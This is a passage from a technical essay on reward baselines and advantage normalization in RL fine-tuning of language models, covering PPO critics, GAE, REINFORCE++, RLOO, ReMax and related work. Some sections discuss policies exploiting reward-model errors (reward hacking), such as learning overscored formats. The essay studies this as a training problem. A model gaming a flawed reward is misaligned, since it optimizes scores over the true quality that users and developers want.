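2. Sampling it raises its probability, and $b^\star$ falls. An action that the policy almost always takes has a small gradient and so gets little weight in $b^\star$, which moves toward 0.5, the average of the other two rewards.
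3. The second action's advantage therefore never drops below 0.133. Every further sample raises its logit by at least $0.133\,\alpha$, and the combined probability of the other two actions shrinks exponentially.
4. The chance of sampling the second action forever is the product of its probabilities at every step. These approach 1 so fast that the product is greater than zero.

The policy therefore has some probability of never finding the best action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this. Only the best action then has a positive advantage, so sampling any action raises the best one's probability. Chung and colleagues prove that the policy then reaches the best action with probability 1, even when the baseline gives higher variance. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best rewards are, which limits its practical use.

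The expected reward is a more practical baseline, and it also led every run to the best action. In these bandits it usually lies above $b^\star$, because good actions become likely and their gradients small. Han and Hu expected the opposite order in language models, so the minimum-variance baseline is not always the more committal of the two.

### Why the expected reward works

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best action when the baseline is the expected reward $V$. Without a baseline, training can get stuck forever on a worse action. The paper also proves that lower variance cannot be the reason for this difference. The expected squared size of the gradient estimate is $\sum_a r(a)^2/\pi(a)$ without a baseline, and it contains the term $\sum_a (r(a)-V)^2/\pi(a)$ when the baseline is $V$. Both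 grow without limit as the policy approaches certainty, because the probabilities of the other actions go to zero.

What matters is how fast the policy commits. Suppose it happens to sample the same action $t$ times in a row. If the combined probability of all other actions falls no faster than $1/t$, the policy is certain to sample one of them eventually. If it falls faster, for example as $1/t^{1.1}$, the policy may never do so. Without a baseline, each sample adds at least a fixed amount to the action's logit, and the probability of the others falls exponentially. With the expected reward as the baseline, and rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of the repeated action is

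$$r(a)-V=\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi(a')\,\big(r(a)-r(a')\big)\;\le\;1-\pi(a).$$

As the action's probability approaches 1, its advantage shrinks along with the remaining probability. Its logit grows only like $\log t$, and the probability of the other actions falls no faster than $1/t$. When the policy samples a better action often enough, $V$ rises above the dominant action's reward, and the dominant action's advantage becomes negative.

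The theorem bounds the expected gap to the best reward after $t$ updates by a constant divided by $t$. It assumes that rewards are bounded and correct on average, that one action is strictly best, and that the baseline is the true expected reward. If the rewards are noisy, the step size must also be proportional to the sampled action's probability and the size of its true advantage, which a developer would not normally know. The constant can be very large. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95 and took about 8 million updates to shift to the best action, worth 0.97.

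Language model training normally uses the ordinary policy gradient, whose steps are not divided by $\pi(a)$ and shrink as one action's probability approaches 1. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that this method reaches the best action at a rate of $1/t$ with a small constant step size and no variance reduction. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant step size, also without a baseline. So getting stuck forever is a problem of the natural gradient, but the ordinary gradient can still get stuck for a long time. In Chung and colleagues' bandit, some ordinary-gradient runs with the low baseline had not reached the best action when training ended. Language model training also has a limited number of updates, so it may end before the policy escapes.

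### An overscored response, sampled early

Chung et al. and Mei et al. both assume that rewards are correct on average, so applying their results to a reward model with systematic errors is an inference. A small example can illustrate it.

In this example, a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0.3. The reward model scores A and C correctly but gives B a score of 0.8, so A still has the highest score. The policy starts with equal probabilities for the three responses and learns by the ordinary policy gradient with a step size of 1. At the start, the mean score and $b^\star$ are both 0.7. Baselines of 0 and 1.4 are equally far from $b^\star$, so they give the first update the same variance. The expected first update is the same for every baseline: +0.10 for A's logit, +0.03 for B's and −0.13 for C's.

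The table shows the probabilities after three updates if the policy samples only B, and if it samples only A.

| Baseline | A, B, C after three samples of B | A, B, C after three samples of A |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 13%, 75%, 13% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Matched (current expected score) | 30%, 40%, 30% | 51%, 24%, 24% |
| High (1.4) | 47%, 6%, 47% | 12%, 44%, 44% |

With the low baseline, three early samples of B, the worst response, raise its probability to three quarters. If the reward model had scored B correctly at 0.1, the same samples would have raised it only to 40%. The low baseline also makes such a run more likely, because each sample of B raises the chance of the next. The probability of sampling B three times in a row is 12% with the low baseline, 4% with the matched one and 1% with the high one. One later sample of A would bring A back from 13% to 39%, but the next sample has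 only a 13% chance of being A.

The high baseline prevents the policy from concentrating on B, but also from concentrating on A, the best response. Sampling A three times reduces its probability to 12%, and the rest goes to responses that the policy has not just sampled, which for a language model include nearly every possible text.

A reward model error that shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount has the same effect as a badly placed baseline. Suppose the baseline stays at 0.7. If the reward model adds 0.7 to every score, the updates are the same as with the original scores and a baseline of 0. If it subtracts 0.7, they are the same as with a baseline of 1.4. Both errors add the same variance, but they send the policy along different paths. With a single baseline for all prompts, the policy would tend to settle early on prompts that the reward model scores too high and keep moving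 away from its own samples on prompts that it scores too low. A critic that lags behind the policy can cause either problem.

### Bad luck and bad scores

Unlike early commitment, the effect of response-dependent error does not depend on the order in which the policy samples responses. If B scores 1.2 instead of 0.8, exact gradients lead the policy to B under every baseline. Even at 0.8, the error makes the first expected update raise B's logit by 0.03, whereas the true rewards would lower it by 0.12. But as A gains probability, the expected score rises above 0.8 and B's advantage becomes negative.

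A baseline that keeps the policy exploring helps only when the highest-scoring response is also a good one. Applied to the proxy reward, Mei and colleagues' guarantee means that the policy will find the response with the highest proxy score. If that response is B, the matched baseline makes the bad outcome certain in the long run, whereas natural gradient with a low baseline might leave the policy stuck on A by chance.

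Repeating a training run with different random seeds can help tell the two problems apart. Early commitment should produce different results from run to run. It should also weaken with smaller steps, as it did in Chung and colleagues' experiments, or with more samples per update. If the policy moves toward the same kind of overscored response in every run, the reward model is the more likely cause.

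### What changes for language models

There is some evidence of this mechanism in language models, but none of it isolates the baseline. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards when training on math problems. They report that a lower quantile reduces entropy and a higher one increases it. However, their proof leaves out the term that cancels the baseline when a policy learns from its own samples. The effect must therefore come from something else, such as finite step size, clipping, reused data or the quantile depending partly on the response's own reward.

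*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed most severely when a model trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, and stayed high when it trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages. This matches the effects of low and high baselines in the bandit, but the test is cruder because discarding half the advantages also changes the expected gradient.

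Clipping, PPO's limit on each update, slows early commitment within a batch but does not stop it from building up over many batches. It also affects entropy directly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping negative-advantage updates raises entropy and clipping positive-advantage ones lowers it. Experiments in *BAPO* (2025) suggest how this fits with the link between positive advantages and commitment. Loosening the upper limit let in more positive updates to rare tokens and slowed the loss of entropy, while loosening the lower limit let in more negative updates to rare tokens and sped it up. Reinforcing a response narrows the policy if the response is already common and spreads it out if it is rare. In the example, a looser upper limit would help A recover after B has taken over, but it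 would equally help a rare overscored response to spread.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* finds that stable learning from an older policy's data generally requires a baseline no higher than the lowest reward, which turns every response into a positive example. In the bandit, a baseline this low commits the policy most strongly to the actions it happens to sample early. But if the data are fixed, the policy's updates do not change which responses it sees next, so it cannot reinforce early luck in its own sampling. Chung and colleagues likewise prove that natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if a separate policy keeps sampling every action often enough and importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies.

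A KL penalty changes the optimal policy. Cao and colleagues show that, with the penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce instead of committing entirely to one. In the example, with a penalty weight of 0.2 and a reference policy that gives all three responses equal probability, the optimum under the proxy reward is 72% A, 26% B and 2% C. The penalty would therefore pull the policy back from an accidental 75% on B. It would not correct the error in B's score, because B's optimal share under the true rewards would be 1%, not 26%.

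## PPO: the learned critic and normalization over the batch

In the three-response example, the most reliable baseline was the policy's current expected score. The exact value is unknown during training, so PPO estimates it with a critic. The critic learns from the same scores as the policy, including their errors. Many implementations then subtract the mean of the whole batch from the advantages and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Some methods drop the critic and use only this last step.

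### What the critic learns

The critic reads the prompt and the response so far, written $h_t$ before token $t$, and predicts the reward still to come. As Lambert explains, PPO charges every token a KL penalty and adds the reward model's score at the last token. The return $G_t$ is the sum of these amounts from token $t$ to the end. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error:

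$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(h_t)-G_t)^2\big].$$

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a fully trained critic therefore predicts

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[r^*\mid h_t] + c(x) + \mathbb{E}[e\mid h_t].$$

Reward noise has zero mean, so it is absent from the critic's expected prediction, although it makes the critic's training data noisier. The prediction includes the full prompt offset $c(x)$, so subtracting the prediction removes the offset. The critic also learns the average response-dependent error, and nothing in its training separates that error from true quality.

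In practice, the critic may train on a given prompt only once or a few times, so it has to infer that prompt's offset from other prompts. That should work for a simple pattern, such as the lower scores that many reward models give to responses to long prompts. An offset that follows no pattern in the text stays in the advantage.

The critic's starting point also matters. Developers usually start it from the reward model, a practice Lambert traces to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. This critic probably starts with some of the reward model's offsets, but the reward model learned to score complete responses, so its output partway through one may be unreliable. Other developers start the critic from the same model as the policy and add a randomly initialized output layer, which contains no information about the offsets.

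Some implementations also stop adjusting the critic's prediction once it has moved a set distance, such as 0.2, from its value when the batch was collected. With that limit, a critic that starts 5 points too low for a prompt would need about 25 batches to correct the error.

### From predictions to advantages

If the critic predicts 4 before a token and 4.5 after it, the token appears to have raised the expected reward by 0.5. With $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$, this one-step estimate is

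$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the one-step estimates into a weighted sum, which most PPO implementations still use:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but $\gamma$ is typically 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the one-step estimate. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $G_t - V(h_t)$, the actual return minus a baseline.

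Suppose again that the reward model scores bulleted lists 2 points too high, and that the policy writes lists half the time. Before the response begins, an accurate critic's prediction includes 1 point of this bonus. Opening with a list raises the prediction by 1 and opening with prose lowers it by 1, so the bonus contributes +1 or −1 to the opening token's advantage. It contributes nothing to the advantages of later tokens, because the prediction already includes either the full 2 points or none of them.

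The policy still learns to write lists even though the critic has learned the error perfectly. The critic only changes which tokens the error reinforces. RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so the bonus also reinforces tokens that have nothing to do with the list. Those extra contributions average out over many samples, so the expected update is the same as with the critic.

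With a discount below 1, an offset would matter even if the critic learned it perfectly. At token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, an offset $c$ adds $\gamma^{T-t}c$ to the return, so it adds more in a short response than in a long one. With $\gamma=0.99$, an offset of 5 adds 1.8 at the start of a 100-token response and 0.7 at the start of a 200-token one. Schulman and colleagues note that discounting biases the gradient no matter how accurate the critic is.

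### When the critic's error becomes a bias

Schulman and colleagues prove that the expected gradient stays correct if the advantage estimate is an unbiased estimate of the return minus any function of the text before the token. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate has this form, so errors in the critic don't bias the gradient, however large they are, but with $\lambda<1$ they do.

To see where the bias comes from, let $u_t$ be the critic's error before token $t$, the amount by which its prediction is too high. Substituting this into the sum, with $\gamma=1$, gives

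$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\,\text{accurate}} - u_t + (1-\lambda)\big(u_{t+1}+\lambda u_{t+2}+\lambda^2 u_{t+3}+\dots\big),$$

where $\hat A_t^{\,\text{accurate}}$ is the estimate an accurate critic would give. The term $-u_t$ depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline and averages out. The errors in the bracket depend on the text after the token, and so on which token the policy chose. They do not average out, and they vanish only when $\lambda=1$ or the errors themselves are zero.

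In this example, a policy opens each response with a list or prose, with equal probability. List responses score 6 and prose responses score 7. The critic correctly predicts 6.5 at the start and 7 after a prose opening, but after a list opening it predicts 8 until the score arrives 20 tokens later. It could make this error if the policy's lists used to score 8 and have since become worse. The last column shows the expected change in the log-odds of opening with a list, per unit of learning rate.

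| $\lambda$ | Advantage of opening a list | Advantage of opening with prose | Expected update toward lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | +0.78 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| 0 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

The reward model ranks prose higher, but with $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, the policy moves toward lists. The final score corrects the critic's prediction by −2, but that correction has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, at the opening token. For a token 100 positions before the end, the weight is 0.6%. Updates to early tokens in long responses therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

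This also affects how quickly a policy picks up the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives a bonus for some rare kind of formatting and the critic has not yet learned to predict it, then with $\lambda<1$ the early tokens that lead to that formatting get little credit. The delay lasts only until the critic learns to predict the bonus, and it slows genuine improvements in the same way.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, since a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples. They still recommend a $\lambda$ below 1, because $\lambda=1$ gives noisy estimates and the bias is small when the critic is reasonably accurate. Their experiments used simulated walking robots, which receive rewards throughout an episode. A language model usually gets its score at the end, so its critic has to predict reward further ahead.

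### Equivalent rewards, different updates

Two reward models that differ only by an offset for each prompt have the same Bradley-Terry loss. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls such rewards equivalent and argues that an algorithm should treat them alike. The paper calls an algorithm invariant if it makes identical policy updates under any two equivalent rewards, given the same prompts and responses. It proves that PPO is not invariant when the critic starts from the same weights under both rewards.

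Suppose two reward models score a response 2 and 7, differing by an offset of 5, and the critic predicts 2 for both. The advantages are 0 and 5. They would be equal only if the critic's prediction also differed by 5. With generalized advantage estimation, the offset $c$ reaches token $t$ as

$$\hat A_t' = \hat A_t + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,c.$$

This is compatible with the proof that offsets cancel from the policy gradient, because Wu and colleagues compare single updates on a fixed set of responses, while the proof concerns the average over everything the policy might have sampled. With $\lambda=\gamma=1$ and responses from the current policy, the formula adds the same $c$ to every token, which changes each individual update but not the average. In that case, an offset that the critic has missed only adds variance.

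With $\lambda<1$, the average can also change, because the amount added to a token's advantage depends on its distance from the end of the response, which the policy influences. Suppose the policy can end its response now or write 20 more tokens, and the critic has missed an offset of +1. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=1$, the token that ends the response gets an extra advantage of 1, while the token that continues it gets only 0.36. The offset therefore pushes the policy toward shorter responses, and an offset of −1 would push it toward longer ones. Until the critic learns the offset, an error that is the same for every response creates a length bias.

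Clipping can also keep an offset from canceling. PPO normally takes several steps on each batch, and the sign of the advantage determines which clipping limit applies. If two responses should have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 but a missed offset turns them into +5.5 and +4.5, PPO raises the probability of both. With large enough steps, both reach the same upper limit, and the difference between their advantages no longer affects the update.

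The theorem depends on its condition about the critic's starting weights. If the second critic started with its predictions shifted by exactly the offset, both critics would make the same errors and PPO would treat the two rewards identically. The difference the theorem describes therefore arises because the critic has to learn the offset. It fades as the critic improves, and lasts longest for offsets that are hard to predict from the prompt.

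The alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, P3O, has no critic. It samples two responses per prompt and uses the difference between their rewards:

$$\tfrac12\,\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The offset cancels within each pair of responses, so it doesn't change P3O's update. Without clipping and importance weights, P3O is the same as RLOO with two responses per prompt.

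The P3O paper compared P3O with PPO on summarization and on questions from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. On the questions, P3O reached higher proxy rewards than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, with policies of both 1 and 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, although P3O's were shorter, averaging 80 tokens against 109. These comparisons used the version of each policy with the highest proxy reward, and P3O's had moved further from the starting policy.

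None of these experiments isolates prompt offsets. P3O also differs from PPO in that it clips whole responses instead of tokens, has no critic, and uses half as many prompts for the same number of responses. A direct test would add known offsets to a reward model's scores and compare PPO's results with and without them.

### One mean for the whole batch

Batch normalization of advantages replaces each advantage by

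$$A^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}.$$

Subtracting the batch mean removes any error that the critic adds equally to every advantage. If rewards have risen by 1 for all prompts and the critic has not caught up, then with $\lambda=1$ every advantage is 1 too high, and subtracting the mean corrects this. With $\lambda=0.95$, the correction works less well because the excess is large near the end of a response and almost zero near the beginning. If all responses are 100 tokens long, the excess averages 0.20, so subtracting the mean leaves an error of +0.80 at the last token and about −0.20 at the early ones.

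Without a critic, the batch mean is the baseline for every prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a good response with a true reward of 1 and a bad one with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores both responses to the first prompt 3 points too high. The batch mean is then 2 and the standard deviation is 1.58.

| Response | True reward | Score | Normalized over the batch | Group mean subtracted first |
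|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, good | 1 | 4 | +1.26 | +1 |
| First prompt, bad | 0 | 3 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Second prompt, good | 1 | 1 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Second prompt, bad | 0 | 0 | −1.26 | −1 |

In this step, training reinforces the bad response to the overscored prompt and suppresses the good response to the other prompt. The offset still cancels over many samples from the same policy, because the batch mean is a valid baseline except for each response's tiny influence on it. But by then the policy may already have settled on its early samples for the overscored prompt, as it did with the low baseline in the bandit.

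The offset also inflates the standard deviation. The good and bad responses to a prompt are 2 apart when the group mean comes off first, but only 0.63 apart otherwise. In general, the variance of the scores is the sum of the variance between prompts and the variance within prompts. Let $s$ be the share that lies between prompts (unrelated to the gradient $s(y)$ used earlier). Dividing by the total standard deviation instead of the within-prompt one multiplies every within-prompt difference by

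$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}} = \sqrt{1-s}.$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.9 and the factor is 0.32. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, which would shrink within-prompt differences to between 81% and 60% of their size. Those figures come from a fixed dataset of responses, and $s$ would be higher for a policy whose responses to the same prompt are more alike.

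This shrinkage applies equally to true differences and response-dependent errors, so it does not make the reward less accurate. It is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, and Adam, the usual optimizer, largely compensates by scaling its steps to the recent size of the gradients. The shrinkage matters more when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, because normalization then shrinks the reward but not the penalty. At $s=0.64$, the penalty becomes 1.67 times as strong relative to the reward.

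The extra noise is harder to undo. If gradient norms are similar across responses, a batch mean needs roughly $1/(1-s)$ times as many samples as an accurate per-prompt baseline to reach the same precision, or 1.5 to 2.8 times as many for the measured shares. However, a method that samples one response per prompt can cover more prompts with the same number of responses.

A single extreme error can also affect the whole batch. In a batch of 1,024 responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, overscoring one response by 50 raises the standard deviation to 1.85. Every other advantage shrinks by 46%, while the overscored response gets an advantage of about 27. Limiting the range of the scores before normalizing prevents this.

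Subtracting the group mean first removes the offsets from both the advantages and the standard deviation. The advantages in each group then sum to zero, so the batch mean is also zero and batch normalization only divides by the standard deviation. Because all prompts share this divisor, their relative weights stay the same within a step, unlike in GRPO, where each prompt has its own divisor.

The batch standard deviation, which divides every advantage, can still change during training. It falls if the policy's responses to each prompt get more similar scores, and an unchanged bonus for length then has a larger effect. A bonus of 0.2 contributes 0.2 to the normalized difference between two responses when the standard deviation is 1, and 0.8 when it is 0.25. Normalization thus keeps the updates large even when the remaining score differences are mostly errors.

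### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method that relies on normalizing advantages over the batch. In its basic form, the policy writes one response to each prompt in a large batch, typically 1,024 or more. Each token's advantage starts as the response's score minus the KL penalties from that token to the end. The algorithm then normalizes these values over the batch and updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective, usually several times per batch. It also limits the range of the scores. Because the KL penalty is part of the reward, normalization rescales the score and the penalty together.

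A variant for harder tasks samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and then normalizes over the batch. It moves the KL penalty into the loss, as GRPO does, but estimates the penalty with a different formula.

Hu and colleagues make three arguments against normalizing within each prompt's group. The group's standard deviation is computed from the same rewards it divides, which biases the advantage estimate. It can also be close to zero when the rewards are similar, which makes the advantages unstable. Finally, a policy that only has to beat its other responses to the same prompt may overfit to the training prompts instead of becoming good overall.

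The proof of bias assumes normally distributed rewards and shows that, on average, the normalized advantage does not equal the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the true mean. Dividing every advantage by a constant 2 would also fail this test, although it only halves the step size. The divisor changes more than the step size only if it differs between prompts and responses, and over a large batch it hardly does. The bias argument therefore supports a shared divisor, but it is not a reason to avoid a per-prompt mean.

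The overfitting argument is even weaker when applied to the baseline. A policy cannot choose its prompts, so comparing responses to the same prompt gives it the information it needs. A response may beat the batch average only because its prompt is easy or because the reward model scores responses to that prompt too highly. The paper also groups RLOO with GRPO as a method that uses the local standard deviation, but RLOO does not divide by a standard deviation.

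For general RLHF, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 human comparisons. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7. With four responses per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. ReMax, which uses the reward for the policy's most predictable response as its baseline, scored 45.1. The model trained with REINFORCE++ produced slightly shorter responses than the one trained with GRPO, 832 tokens compared with 860.

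The claim about reward hacking is based on the training curves. GRPO's proxy reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ gained reward with a much smaller divergence. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's curve as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model, but neither proxy reward nor KL divergence measures true reward. The closest measure of true reward here is the benchmark, where the two methods tied.

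The difference in KL divergence has simpler possible explanations. GRPO's normalization does not rescale its KL penalty, which is a separate term, so the same coefficient can restrain the policy less. In REINFORCE++, differences between prompts shrink the within-prompt signal, which may make the policy change more slowly. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, with a gold model scoring the responses, would show whether GRPO gained more proxy reward while reducing response quality.

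The remaining comparisons use tasks with checkable answers. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 30 AIME 2024 questions: accuracy on those questions | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Same models on AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Same models on AIME 2025, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles, average over difficulty levels | 55.7 | 62.1 |
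| Trained on MATH: accuracy on MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Same models on AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Same models on AMC 2023 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five competitions (group-mean variant) | 22.6 | 24.1 |

The test with 30 questions gives the clearest evidence of overfitting. The model trained with GRPO almost memorized the training questions and could solve practically no new ones, even with 16 attempts. However, Hu and colleagues compared the two models at different stages, since the one trained with REINFORCE++ had learned less of the training set. The rewards came from checking answers, so the test shows overfitting to prompts but provides little evidence about the effects of a faulty reward model.

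On the tool-use task, PPO with a critic scored 21.9, lower than the other two methods. Most of REINFORCE++'s lead over GRPO came from one competition, AIME 2025, and it scored slightly lower than GRPO on AIME 2024. Some of the gap could also be due to the different KL formula.

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues recommend a per-prompt baseline for difficult tasks. They report that when a model has to call tools over several turns, many responses contain nothing useful and can destabilize training, and that subtracting the group mean helps. If every response to a prompt fails, subtracting the group mean makes all their advantages zero, whereas subtracting the batch mean would make them all negative and push the policy away from those responses.

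They also recommend rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 for the version without the group mean. Normalization over the batch turns both scales into the same numbers, so the benefit must come from something else. It may come from the KL penalty inside the reward, whose relative weight halves when the gap between success and failure doubles.

### Magistral's ablation

The AI company Mistral tested the choice of divisor while developing its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) describes a method close to the group-mean variant of REINFORCE++, which subtracts the group mean and then normalizes over each minibatch, the set of responses used for one optimization step. Mistral compared this with normalizing within each group and with no normalization. It found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how fast responses grew longer, and kept minibatch normalization.

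This result can be reconciled with those of Hu and colleagues. *Magistral* used no KL penalty, so changing the scale of the advantages could not change the relative strength of a separate term. Adam would therefore cancel most of the difference between minibatch normalization and no normalization.

Mistral's choice of training problems may explain why group normalization also made little difference. The researchers removed problems that the model almost always or never solved, along with groups in which all responses had the same outcome. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.4 at a success rate of 20% and 0.5 at 50%, so group normalization divides by nearly the same number for all problems of moderate difficulty. The methods could differ more on a less selective set of problems.

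Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a large study of training methods, as support for batch normalization. ScaleRL found it only "slightly superior" to group normalization in efficiency and final performance, which is close to Mistral's result.

Mistral's rewards also came from fixed rules. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 and a wrong one 0.1, with small adjustments for length and language. These rewards don't have the prompt offsets that a Bradley-Terry model produces, although problems still differ in difficulty. The ablation therefore suggests that the divisor matters little when rewards are rule-based, problems are moderately difficult and the advantages are already centered on each prompt. It did not replace the per-prompt mean with a batch mean, which is the step that leaves a reward model's prompt offsets in the advantages.

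## Baselines taken from other responses to the same prompt

Subtracting the score of another response to the same prompt removes the prompt's offset, because both scores contain it. A batch mean cannot remove this offset, and PPO's critic has to learn it for each prompt, which is more complicated. The other response may be a sample from the same group, the policy's greedy output, or one from a set written before training. These baselines differ mainly in what happens when the reward model misjudges one of the responses.

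### Leave-one-out and the group mean

Let $r_1,\dots,r_G$ be the scores of a group and $\bar r$ their mean. The advantages under RLOO and Dr.GRPO are then

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{mean}} = r_i - \bar r.$$

The other scores sum to $G\bar r - r_i$, so

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r), \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,A_i^{\text{LOO}}.$$

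*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) proposed RLOO as a replacement for PPO in RLHF that needs less compute, using an estimator that Kool and colleagues published in 2019. The paper compares the leave-one-out mean to a parameter-free critic, since it re-estimates the current policy's expected reward for the prompt at every step. A moving average of all past rewards takes less compute, but it is a single number for all prompts, so the differences between the prompts' offsets remain in the advantages.

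Unlike the leave-one-out mean, the group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, because it contains $1/G$ of the response's own score. Han and Hu point out that this only multiplies the gradient by the fixed factor $(G-1)/G$, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. The factor is 1/2 for groups of two and 15/16 for groups of 16. This scaling matters when another part of the update does not shrink with it. For example, if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, using the group mean with groups of two makes the penalty twice as strong relative to the reward as under RLOO.

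Both baselines remove a prompt offset exactly in every sampled group, even an offset that no critic could predict from the prompt's text.

A leave-one-out baseline is noisy because it averages only $G-1$ scores. If gradient norms are unrelated to rewards, $G$ responses with this baseline give about as precise a gradient as $G-1$ responses with the exact expected reward as the baseline. In a group of two, estimating the baseline therefore uses about half the information.

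### A greedy response as the baseline

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes the baseline from a single extra response. For each prompt, the policy samples one response and generates a second greedily, choosing the most probable token at every step. The advantage is the sampled response's score minus the greedy response's score. The greedy response depends on the prompt and the policy's parameters but not on the sampled response, so subtracting its score doesn't change the expected update.

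Li and colleagues designed ReMax to avoid training a critic. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, the critic took up 46% of GPU memory, including its activations, gradients and optimizer states. ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO. However, ReMax generates a response that it uses only for comparison, whereas RLOO also trains on every response it uses in a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer RLOO for this reason.

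When the baseline is the greedy response's score, the prompt offset cancels exactly, as it does within a group. But that score also contains the greedy response's own error. If the reward model scores the greedy response 2 points too high, every sampled response to the prompt gets an advantage 2 points too low. The expected update doesn't change, but the policy moves away from whatever it samples, as it did with the high baseline in the bandit. The same error recurs each time the prompt is used, until the policy's greedy response changes, whereas the error in a leave-one-out baseline varies from one group to the next.

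### Stored responses as the baseline

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled the comparison responses before reinforcement learning began. The starting model wrote up to five responses to each training prompt, and the reward model scored them. During training, Shen and colleagues took the score of each new response, subtracted the mean of that prompt's stored scores, and passed the result, called the contrastive reward, to PPO.

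This method keeps PPO's critic, so the stored scores do not need to be updated as the policy changes. They remove the offset from the reward before it reaches the critic. This can reduce bias as well as variance, because an offset that the critic has not learned can bias PPO's updates when the product of the discount $\gamma$ and the parameter $\lambda$ is below 1. The product was 0.95 in these experiments.

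To keep rewards at their original size, Shen and colleagues multiplied the contrastive reward by the running mean of the original scores divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards. This partly undoes the baseline's removal of constant offsets, because adding 5 to every score leaves the contrastive rewards unchanged but increases the multiplier. The multiplier can also be erratic early in training, when the policy is still close to the model that wrote the stored responses, because its denominator is near zero.

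Their theoretical argument is that contrastive rewards make training robust to reward errors. It assumes that true and proxy rewards are both either 0 or 1. Let $f_0$ be the probability that the reward model gives a bad response a 1, and $f_1$ the probability that it gives a good response a 0. Their theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[r - r_{\text{base}}] = (1-f_0-f_1)\;P(r\neq r_{\text{base}})\;\big(2P(r^*=1)-1\big),$$

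where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a stored response. Shen and colleagues conclude that prompts on which the reward model often errs have less influence, because the first factor is smaller for them.

The factor $1-f_0-f_1$, which gives unreliable prompts less influence, is present even without a baseline. If the error rates are the same for all responses to a prompt and the policy gives a good response with probability $p$, its expected score is $f_0 + (1-f_0-f_1)\,p$. Subtracting the expected score of the stored responses, which are good with probability $p_{\text{base}}$, gives $(1-f_0-f_1)(p-p_{\text{base}})$. This removes the prompt offset $f_0$ and leaves the factor unchanged.

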